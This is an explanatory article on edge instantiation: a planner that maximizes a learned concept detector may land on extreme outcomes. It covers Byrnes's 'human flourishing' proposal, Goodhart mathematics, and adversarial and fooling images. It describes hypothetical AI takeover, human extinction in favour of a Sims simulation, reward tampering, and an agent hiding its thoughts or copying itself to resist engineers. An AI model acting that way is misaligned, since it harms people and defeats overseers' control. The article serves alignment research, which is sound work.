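# Edge instantiation when a planner maximizes a learned concept detector

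## How a planner comes to maximize a learned concept

Edge instantiation is a hypothesized failure of AI systems that search for the best way to reach a goal. Designers give the system a function that scores possible outcomes, and the system looks for the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring outcome is so extreme that people would consider it a strange example of what the designers meant, or not an example at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in the 2010s, chiefly for goals that programmers write out or teach by example.

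The same failure could affect a system whose goal is one of its own concepts. An AI that has learned a great deal about the world will have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to follow human conversation. Engineers might attach reward to that concept instead of defining flourishing themselves. The system would then plan toward whatever activates the concept most strongly, and it is far from obvious what that would be.

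Steven Byrnes has worked through this idea for brain-like AGI, his term for artificial general intelligence built on learning algorithms similar to those a human brain runs during a lifetime. Nobody has built such a system. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) considers it more similar to the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than to the large language models of the 2020s, so his concerns about it would need further argument to apply to today's chatbots.

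### The agent and its thought assessors

In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have yet to invent. A reinforcement learner adjusts its behavior according to a reward signal. A model-based one also learns to predict what its actions would lead to, so it can evaluate a plan before acting. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. In people, the steering subsystem centers on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In an AI, programmers would write the steering subsystem.

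Byrnes claims that the cortex starts out blank, which evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would dispute. Engineers could build an agent that learns from scratch even if he is wrong about brains.

Such an agent has a world model, a large learned structure that it uses to understand its surroundings and predict the results of its plans. A programmer who opened it up would find patterns of activation among artificial neurons, with no labels to show which pattern stood for the moon and which for being in debt.

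In Byrnes's account, a thought generator draws on the world model to produce thoughts, which include memories, images and plans. Thought assessors are learned functions that each judge the current thought. Byrnes suggests that in people, some assessors predict bodily reactions such as goosebumps or a release of the stress hormone cortisol, and the steering subsystem corrects them afterwards, once it is clear which reaction was appropriate. One assessor estimates valence, which is roughly how appealing the thought is. Thoughts with high valence tend to persist, and the agent carries them out if they are plans, while thoughts with low valence give way to the next one. Such an agent "wants" something if thoughts involving that thing get high valence.

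Programmers could replace the goosebumps with assessors of their own. Byrnes imagines some for safety ("this plan involves me being helpful") and some for a task ("this plan will lead to a better solar panel"). He also imagines one for every word in the dictionary. These would not steer the agent, but would only help programmers follow what it is thinking about.

He also offers a simple model of how valence attaches to concepts. Thoughts have pieces. The thought of a moon poster on a wall contains "the moon", "a poster on a wall" and "a white circle on a black background", and the valence of the whole is something like a weighted average over them. If piece *i* has valence *vᵢ* and weight *wᵢ* in the thought, then

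valence of the thought = *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *wₙvₙ*

The weights depend on how the agent happens to be thinking about the matter, including which aspects it attends to.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who, at an impressionable age, hears their greatest idol declare that the moon is wonderful and takes it to heart. The valence of "the moon" goes up. Moon-themed trading cards and volunteering for a lunar mission become attractive because both thoughts include the moon, while a villain's plan to blow up the moon becomes horrifying. Byrnes grants that it hardly makes sense to call the moon good, since the moon is neither an action nor a state of affairs that anyone could bring about, but people have such attitudes anyway. If someone keeps asking why a thing is worth doing, the answers eventually end at something the person simply finds appealing, and changing valence changes what the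 person finds appealing in this way.

### Making an AI want "human flourishing"

The proposal, which Byrnes published in 2023, is to do the same thing to an AI on purpose.

Engineers first train the agent as though they cared only about its abilities, until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing". It has to grasp the concept before it is able and willing to resist the engineers, for instance by hiding its thoughts or making backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two points in training. Isolating the agent might help, as might an initial stage in which it only watches and predicts.

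The next step is to find the concept inside the unlabeled world model. One crude method is to show the agent many videos and record which neurons become active when a character says "human flourishing". Alternatively, people can label good examples of the concept in the videos, second by second, and use the labels to train a new thought assessor. Both methods produce a concept detector, a learned function that scores how strongly a thought, plan or situation matches a concept.

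The engineers then have to check what the pattern represents. If it activates whenever someone in a video says "human flourishing", it might represent flourishing itself or just a person saying the phrase. Byrnes would look at when the neurons fire and what they connect to, though he admits that this requires interpretability tools (methods for reading the inside of a neural network) of uncertain quality.

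They then give the concept a very high valence and, to be safe, set the valence of everything else to zero. The weighted sum above reduces to the valence of "human flourishing" times the concept's weight in the thought, so the agent ranks its plans only by how strongly each one activates the concept.

If everything else's valence were set to zero, the agent would see no appeal in recharging its own battery unless it worked out, each time, how a full battery serves human flourishing. An omniscient planner could do that, but a real one needs habits. Byrnes would therefore let the old valences fade gradually while useful behaviors gain new valence from the flourishing they contribute to. But the code doesn't distinguish habits from final goals, so the agent might, on reflection, decide to pursue a habit as a goal, which is a risk that zeroing was meant to remove. Byrnes claims only to expect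 that a habit's borrowed valence will stay below that of the concept it came from.

Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as a placeholder and regards the best target as an open question. He chose it partly because people can recognize it in concrete situations. A more careful philosophical target, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, mostly brings to mind essays and thought experiments, and he would have no idea how to judge whether a given scene matched it. To find the right activations for "I am being helpful", engineers would have to catch the AI sincerely helping, but an AI with ulterior motives can look the same from the outside.

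### Where the best match may lie

An option's score is the number the detector gives it. Its true value is how well it fits what the designers meant by the concept. The planner is the part of the agent that proposes options, compares their scores and picks one. It uses only the scores. The designers care about true value but have no direct way to put it into the machine. If the training went well, score and true value agree in ordinary situations like those in the videos. But a planner that searches for the highest score anywhere is not limited to such situations.

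Byrnes doubts that the agreement would survive, because he sees a concept like this as a "fuzzy bundle of learned associations". Healthy children, long friendships, absorbing work and cheerful streets might each activate it to some degree, and no underlying definition specifies how much of one makes up for the lack of another. He infers that no future would match the whole bundle perfectly. A very powerful agent would have to choose the best imperfect match, which could be strange or even catastrophic.

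He guesses that the agent might take over the world and keep people and their societies from ever changing, because change would lower the match with a concept it learned from people as they are now. He concedes that it might also stop humans from altering themselves into something superficially different for the same reason, no matter how well the altered humans would have lived.

Or the agent might wipe out humanity and run an endless, modified game of *The Sims*, the video game in which a player looks after simulated households. Byrnes expects *The Sims* to be a poor match for human flourishing. But the agent would still choose it if it matched better than anything the agent could feasibly do with real people, because a maximizer takes the highest-scoring option even when all of them score badly.

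Byrnes offers these as illustrations and does not derive them from a worked-out model. He also points out that someone who loves the moon would be appalled to see it vanish, and that an AI with the same attitude to human flourishing might be just as appalled to see flourishing disappear from the universe. He thinks such an AI could exterminate humanity or could bring about a rather good future, and he does not know how to narrow the range.

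Yudkowsky's account gives a reason to expect bad outcomes more often than chance would suggest. He claims that, for most goals people might formalize or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. His best-known example comes from an exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. When Hibbard first began to think about how to give AIs good values, he suggested giving them the goal of making humans smile. An AI could learn to recognize smiles from pictures of smiling people, and he hoped that pursuing smiles would lead it to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would instead fill all the space it could ever reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

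If the AI's goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible, and matter is limited, then each face should be as small as it can be while still counting as a smile. Nobody mentioned size when setting the goal, because in every example a smile was as wide as a human mouth. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has observed more generally that an optimizer maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. The ambiguity of the instruction is therefore only part of the problem. An AI that picked at random among all the things resembling smiles might surprise its designers, but one that picks the top scorer systematically lands on an extreme because of the statistics of selection.

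Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why he expects simple repairs to fail. An AI is told to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside. The designers pictured four buckets of water, but four thousand score higher, so the AI floods the building. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which build more machines and flood the building again. The rule removed one extreme option, but the highest-scoring option left is also extreme. Yudkowsky holds that the problem would matter in practice for advanced AI and that most simple patches would leave some form of it in place, though he does not conclude that it is unsolvable.

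He also warns that a weak AI with the smile goal would behave just as its designers hoped during testing, because it could only raise the number of smiles by pleasing people. Only a more capable AI could make the molecular faces.

The best reason to hope that Byrnes's agent would do better than Hibbard's is that a concept good enough for discussing flourishing with people is much less crude than a smile classifier. This reason is limited because knowledge in the agent's world model changes its decision only if it changes the score, so the agent could know that people would reject the *Sims* future and still choose it.

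Several other failures can end in equally strange behavior and have different causes:

- If engineers pick the wrong concept, such as "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", then the score misses what they meant even on ordinary examples, before any search for extremes.
- If the concept drifts, the world model keeps changing as the agent learns until the frozen detector points at something else, perhaps something as arbitrary as paperclips.
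- If the agent tampers with its reward signal, or with its own beliefs about how much flourishing there is, it raises the reading without bringing about anything that matches the concept.

Byrnes expects his agent to avoid deliberately deceiving itself, because it would judge a plan to do so, like any other thought, by its present values. Someone who loves the moon, for example, would not want to be tricked into believing that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon. This does not prevent edge instantiation, because the extreme option does score highest by the agent's present values.

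### Byrnes's later verdict

Byrnes called this a plan for "mediocre" alignment and aimed only for a future much better than today's world. In 2023 he had no strong reason to think it would either work or fail, which made him more hopeful than colleagues who expected a powerful AI to end up with a goal nobody had chosen.

He has since revised the chapter of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* on this approach, most recently in January 2026, but the changes are small. He still objects to relentlessly optimizing a frozen concept and still uses the *Sims* example. He is slightly more guarded about whether engineers could install the desire in the first place, which he was "pretty optimistic" about in 2024 and now calls "pretty plausible".

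Byrnes's other writings show a larger shift in his views. At the end of 2025, *My AGI safety research* compared plans that edit an AI's desires directly, as this one does, with plans that give it a reward function modeled on human social instincts. He found "severe issues" in both and was unsure whether anyone could solve them. He disliked that directly edited desires clash with continuous learning, unfamiliar situations, and the need to decide what an old concept covers in a new world. He was also unnerved that no agent has ever had a motivation system like this one.

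By July 2026, Byrnes was leaning clearly toward social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls himself "much more pessimistic" about the alternative. He still has ideas for installing some targets in an AI that optimizes ruthlessly, but he thinks these targets must be simple, concrete, or tied to an immediate check or to people's feelings. He does not know how to install a target that takes a long description in ordinary language, such as what an idealized version of humanity would want. He also knows of no goal that would let a ruthless optimizer help reduce the risk of human extinction without making it a cause of extinction itself.

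These complaints are more about drift than about the pull toward extreme options, so they count against the plan as a whole more than they confirm Yudkowsky's argument. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma that combines the two problems and applies to any AI whose desires come from labeled examples. If the designers keep correcting the AI's reactions with new labels, it eventually invents technologies that create situations where the labels don't match the designers' intentions, and it follows the labels. If they stop correcting it at some point, the AI keeps learning about a changing world, and its old reactions no longer mean what they meant when the designers approved them. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has not found a way to avoid both.

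## Why the highest-scoring option is rarely an ordinary one

The option with the highest score is likely to be unusual, however the detector is built. It may rank first because it sacrifices something the score doesn't measure, or because the detector scored it too high. Toy examples can show how each of these happens, and in some, searching hard leads to a good result.

### Variables that the score ignores

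Russell's observation about unconstrained features applies whenever an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls. He warns that if people care about one of the other variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

An optimizer often pushes the variables its objective ignores to extremes because doing so frees up something useful. When it doesn't, the optimizer doesn't need to move them. Molecular smiley faces, for instance, are tiny because that leaves matter for more of them, but with unlimited matter they could be any size.

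In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when the ignored variables get worse. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A robot is given an objective that increases with some attributes and leaves out the others. All the attributes count toward a shared limit, so more of one leaves less room for the rest, and each has a minimum value.

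Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed budget on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. People care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four amounts can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome for people is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective, because the other two are harder to measure, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In the paper's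 simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends below where it started whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The floor at zero limits the damage in this example. The second theorem covers worlds with lower floors. If an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually makes the world at least as bad as any given level. The theorem also requires, roughly, that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. With some technical conditions, this holds if each attribute, as it grows, brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses.

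These proofs depend heavily on the shared budget. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa on related mathematics, objects that the model rules out improving one thing without making another worse, and that such improvements are clearly possible in the real world. But the commenter grants that the trade-offs are real once resources are fully allocated. A weak system might therefore improve people's health and friendships together for a long time, while a very powerful one would reach the point where improving one means sacrificing some of the other.

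The theorem doesn't cover attributes that merely count for too little, and a learned concept of human flourishing would presumably respond at least slightly to most of what people care about. But a detector might respond to an attribute only within the range covered by its training data. Beyond that range, the attribute is in effect missing from the score, as size was in the smiles example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could avoid the loss. If they keep replacing the objective with one based on the attributes they currently care about most, the robot improves the world step by step. This requires the robot to change things slowly enough for people to react and not to waste resources. If it might waste them, switching it off immediately is the best worst-case policy. The method doesn't cover a frozen detector, because engineers no longer update it.

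### The winner's luck

Now suppose that the detector ignores nothing and is merely imprecise. For every option,

score = true value + error

where the errors average out to zero. The detector overrates some options and underrates others. The option at the top has probably had a lucky error, because luck is one of the things that could have put it there.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) explain that people who estimate the value of each alternative and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 alternatives, it is about two standard deviations, as Luke Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat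 It*. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's other figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but kept the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart.

Searching is useful only if options differ in value, so suppose that each option's true value and error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of *n* standard normal draws averages about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. The highest-scoring option's expected score is √2 times as large, or about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

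True value and error have the same distribution here, and the search sees only their sum, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. The winner's expected true value is therefore 1.1 for the best of 10 options, 2.3 for the best of 1,000 and 3.4 for the best of a million. More generally, when both parts are normal with mean zero, the expected true value of an option with score *s* is

*s* × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

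The highest-scoring option in a million scores twice its true value, but it is still worth much more than the highest-scoring option in a thousand. Someone who cares only about true value should therefore take the highest-scoring option and, if searching takes little compute, keep searching.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge about how valuable such alternatives usually are. In the example above, it would cut every score in half. The forecasts would become accurate, but the order of the options would stay the same, so the planner would pick the same one. The correction changes the choice only if the planner has information that some scores are less reliable than others.

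### A rare, large error

Suppose next that one option in a thousand gets an extra error of +20, regardless of its true value. Designers who tested the detector on 100 options would have a 90% chance of never seeing this error.

| Options searched | Winner's score, normal errors only | Winner's true value | Winner's score, with rare +20 errors | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
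| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 |

An option with the extra 20 points beats almost any option without them. If the search contains exactly one such option, it wins, and its true value is zero on average because the error occurs at random. The chance that a search contains none is 90% with 100 options but only 37% with 1,000. The winner's expected true value peaks at about 1.6 with roughly 150 options and falls to about 0.6 with roughly 2,500, while its expected score keeps rising. Researchers call it overoptimization when further search raises the score but lowers the true value.

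After that, the true value recovers. A search through a million options contains about a thousand with the extra 20 points, and the planner in effect picks the best of those. It does as well as it would with a thousand options and no large errors, so the flaw wastes most of the search but doesn't make the outcome worse than average.

### Heavy and light tails

The true value recovers because the large error has a fixed size. If there were also an error of +200 for one option in a million, the true value would fall again, and if there were always rarer and larger errors, it might never recover permanently.

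Statisticians describe this in terms of a distribution's tail, meaning how quickly the probability drops as values get more extreme. The normal distribution has a light tail. A draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. If true value and error are both normally distributed, a very high sum therefore most likely includes a fair amount of each. With a heavy tail, the probability drops more slowly than any exponential function, and a very high sum usually comes from an extreme value of just one of them.

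*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this in two theorems about options that score above some threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value, and both describe how the average true value of these options changes as the threshold rises.

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value goes back to that of an option picked at random.
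- If the tail of the error is lighter than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

The second theorem covers the example with the +20 errors, but it guarantees a good outcome only once the search has considered enough options. An actual search might stop at 2,500, which may be too few.

A heavy-tailed error is also harmless if the true value has an even heavier tail, because enormous scores then come mostly from enormous true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a version of this for power laws, a common family of heavy-tailed distributions. They also show that when true values are confined between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, the chosen option's true value rises and then levels off as the search intensifies, whereas power-law errors eventually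 bring it back down to where it would have been without any search.

They offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the score and the true value have correlation *ρ*, selecting a fraction of the options smaller than √(*ρ*⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even at a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious, though. In one of their examples, where true value and error both follow power laws, it would set the limit at about one option in 256, but selection becomes counterproductive only at around one in four million.

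### Errors that fall on bad options

If the errors are independent of true value, selecting for a high score can at worst fail to improve on a random choice. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" was the wrong word for a lack of improvement. A co-author replied that a random outcome might itself be a catastrophe if a superintelligent system brought it about, and that a result worse than random would require some dependence between error and true value.

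Edge instantiation does require the detector's error to depend on true value. The *Sims* future is supposed to be much worse than an ordinary one, so the detector has to make especially large errors on very bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail gets thicker as the true value gets worse. Such a detector could look equally accurate at every level by the usual measures. As selection on its score gets stronger, the expected true value of the chosen option falls toward minus infinity, because extreme errors are most common among the worst options.

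Dependence between true value and error isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025) find that if the two are jointly normal, true value keeps rising with the score as long as it varies more than the error does, even if they are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, where the least valuable options have the largest errors, true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. A lighter tail is not always safer, because true value in this example falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

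Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues describe a detector that makes no errors on options whose true value is more than one standard deviation from the average, and normal errors with a variance of 4 on the rest. If it made such errors on every option, selecting for higher scores would keep raising the true value. But the best options never get a lucky error, so at very high scores mediocre options outnumber them. The paper gives the limiting true value as zero, while working through the example gives a limit of one, the top of the mediocre range. Either way, the true value stops growing. Making a detector more accurate about excellent options can therefore make it a worse target for search.

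### Which form of Goodhart's law this is

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types.

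In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between them. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests. The example with two normal distributions is also of this type. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the difference.

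Edge instantiation is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of smiles. A smile on a human-looking face ordinarily indicates a happy human, but not in a world that contains far more lifeless copies of humans than humans. The reviewer doubts that independent random noise is a good model of this. A co-author of the post agrees that the extremal type is probably more important than the regressional type studied in the post, and also counts the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as extremal.

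The +20 example can be regressional, if the large errors occur at random, or extremal, if they occur on a particular kind of strange option, such as molecular faces. Demski and Garrabrant note that the extremal type is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as the search scales up. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that a weak AI with the smile goal would pass its tests.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of long answers, which might tend to be good because informative answers are long. Picking longer answers would then not make them better. Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or system that manipulates the measure on purpose, but edge instantiation does not. A search with no information about a detector's weaknesses will still find them, because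 some of the highest scores occur there.

### Measuring search pressure

So far, the number of options has measured search pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for score. Researchers call this kind of search best-of-*n*. They draw *n* options from a base distribution, the spread of ordinary options the search starts from, and keep the highest-scoring one.

Many searches don't draw a list of options, so researchers also use KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen options is from the base distribution. If an option *x* has probability *Q*(*x*) under the base distribution and the search picks it with probability *P*(*x*), the KL divergence is the average of log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over the options the search picks. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

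For best-of-*n* the calculation is short. Let *u* be the share of the base distribution that an option outscores. An ordinary option is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. For the winner to have a given *u*, the other *n* − 1 options must all score lower, so its probability density is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this density is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, and the winner's log *u* averages −1/*n*. Unless options tie for first place,

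KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For any detector, this comes to 1.4 nats for 10 options, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. In the example with the +20 errors, overoptimization begins at about 4 nats and ends at about 7.

A planner that builds its plans piece by piece can optimize far harder than one that picks the best of a set of samples. Suppose a plan involves 100 independent yes-or-no choices, each ordinarily equally likely to go either way. A planner that fixes all of them has moved 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats, from the ordinary distribution of plans. Best-of-*n* would need more than 10³⁰ options to move as far.

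KL divergence measures how improbable the planner's choices would ordinarily be, not how strange or harmful they are. A hundred harmless choices add up to the same 69 nats. A small divergence doesn't prove safety either, because Kwa and colleagues also show that when errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can reach enormous average scores while staying very close to the base distribution.

### What kind of error a detector makes

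Whether hard search helps or hurts therefore depends on how a detector's errors are distributed and which options they fall on. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence in reward models, which are trained to score a chatbot's answers by how much people would approve of them. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. The scores for 30,000 strings of random word fragments were more ambiguous but compatible with a light tail. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest improvements over the chatbot's ordinary texts. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

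If those errors were also independent of quality, more search should have kept improving the answers. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because the texts that a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike. They also say the OpenAI models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

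The tail and the dependence both vary with the detector and the set of options, so measurements on chatbot texts don't establish what happens with other detectors or options. A detector for human flourishing could make small, harmless errors about every scene in its training videos and huge errors about situations that a powerful planner could build. To find out, one would have to examine the inputs that activate a learned detector most strongly when the search isn't limited to familiar inputs.

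## What artificial networks and brains respond to most strongly

Researchers have done this kind of search mainly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image's pixel values and compute a score for each category they have learned, such as "cat" or "school bus". Each score is the output of a concept detector. Images suit these experiments because anyone can look at the image that scores highest for "cat" and judge whether it shows a cat.

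The results of a search depend on which images it covers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first searched real images that their networks had not trained on to find those that most activated a given neuron. These images looked alike in some way; for one neuron, for example, they were handwritten digits with a round stroke at the bottom. The team then used an optimizer to alter the pixels. For almost every image, this produced versions that the networks misclassified, although people could hardly tell them from the original.

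### Climbing the score

The usual search method is gradient ascent on the input. During training, engineers adjust a network's internal weights to reduce its errors. Gradient ascent on the input leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. It starts from a photograph or from random noise and calculates, for each color value, how fast the score would rise if that value increased. This list of slopes is the gradient. It then moves every value a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

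new image = old image + step size × gradient of the score

A single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every pixel, so the search doesn't have to test the pixels one at a time.

Szegedy and colleagues used a related method to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong category of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried, and could make AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

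Random changes to an image are far less effective at fooling a network than adversarial ones. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the digits easy to read, but the networks they targeted got every one wrong.

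Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this difference with a simple detector whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

score = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*

Suppose the optimizer may change each input by at most *ε*. To raise the score as much as possible, it increases every input with a positive weight by *ε* and decreases every input with a negative weight by *ε*. If there are *n* inputs and their weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The effect of these tiny changes on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs.

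A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, and let each input change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. If all the changes match the signs of their weights, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

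If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a cat, a rise of 5.9 takes the probability from 5% to 95%, while the random changes leave it at about 5%.

Even the best of a million random changes would raise the score by only about 0.07. Selecting it applies 12.8 nats of search pressure, whereas choosing the sign of all 150,528 individual changes applies about 104,000 nats. Engineers who tested this detector by adding random noise to its inputs would conclude that it was very stable.

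Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers design real networks to behave almost like weighted sums because this makes them easier to train. Changing the input by a single step along the signs of the gradient caused errors in a wide variety of models. When the step could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that such classifiers have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label.

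### Images that resemble nothing

Adversarial examples stay close to a real image by design, so a search that starts from noise and has no such constraint is a better comparison for a planner.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches by simulated evolution. They kept the image with the highest score for each category, altered it at random, and replaced it whenever an altered version scored higher. Within 50 generations, they had images that a digit classifier labeled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. The images looked nothing like digits, although the researchers had hoped to get recognizable pictures.

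AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only about 22%, though the images for 45 categories reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then switched to an encoding that favors symmetry and repetition. The median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs, but people couldn't have guessed the category from the image.

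Many of these regular images did contain fragments of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some images repeated one fragment many times, and in many of these, removing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fragments are enough because the networks learn only to tell categories apart. An image therefore needs the features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 categories, but not those that starfish share with other animals.

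Combining detectors gave limited protection. An evolutionary search that maximized the average score of three networks with different designs still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the fooling images, which made new ones much harder to find for the photograph classifier but no harder for the digit classifier.

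Gradient ascent from a blank or noisy image gives similar results. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, uses it to find out what individual neurons detect. Without constraints, it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in photographs tends to appear, but the noise dominates. Olah and colleagues suspect that the patterns come partly from how these networks skip pixels when they condense an image. Researchers get recognizable pictures only by adding constraints that favor natural-looking images.

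Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One neuron described in the article responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Byrnes's cruder method for locating "human flourishing" in the world model could pick up a similar mixture. The highest-scoring situation might then score well because of the part of the mixture unrelated to flourishing.

### Newer networks

Networks built since these experiments recognize photographs far better than AlexNet did, and engineers have spent a decade trying to make networks resist adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) checked whether the highest-scoring images had become more sensible.

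One of the networks Salvatore and colleagues tested was CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Because CLIP can score an image against any phrase, it resembles Byrnes's detector more than a classifier with fixed categories does. A photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 for the phrase "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent to produce images that scored at least 0.6 for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise. They did the same for a string of random letters, and those images looked no different.

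The earlier fooling images could at best match the scores of real photographs, because a probability can't exceed 100%. With CLIP, real photographs score well below the maximum, and the noise images outscored them by far more than real photographs outscored ordinary noise. A maximizer with complete control over the pixels would therefore choose one of these noise images over any photograph of a bedroom.

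Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how varied the accepted images are. They collected many images that a network assigned to one category with over 90% probability and measured the variance *λ* along each independent direction in which the images differed. The effective number of directions is

(*λ₁* + *λ₂* + … + *λₙ*)² / (*λ₁*² + *λ₂*² + … + *λₙ*²)

which equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and *n* if it is the same along every direction. For real photographs of one category, the answer is about 20. For the images that a standard classifier accepts, it is more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues infer that for every concept there are exponentially many images that the network accepts and people would reject.

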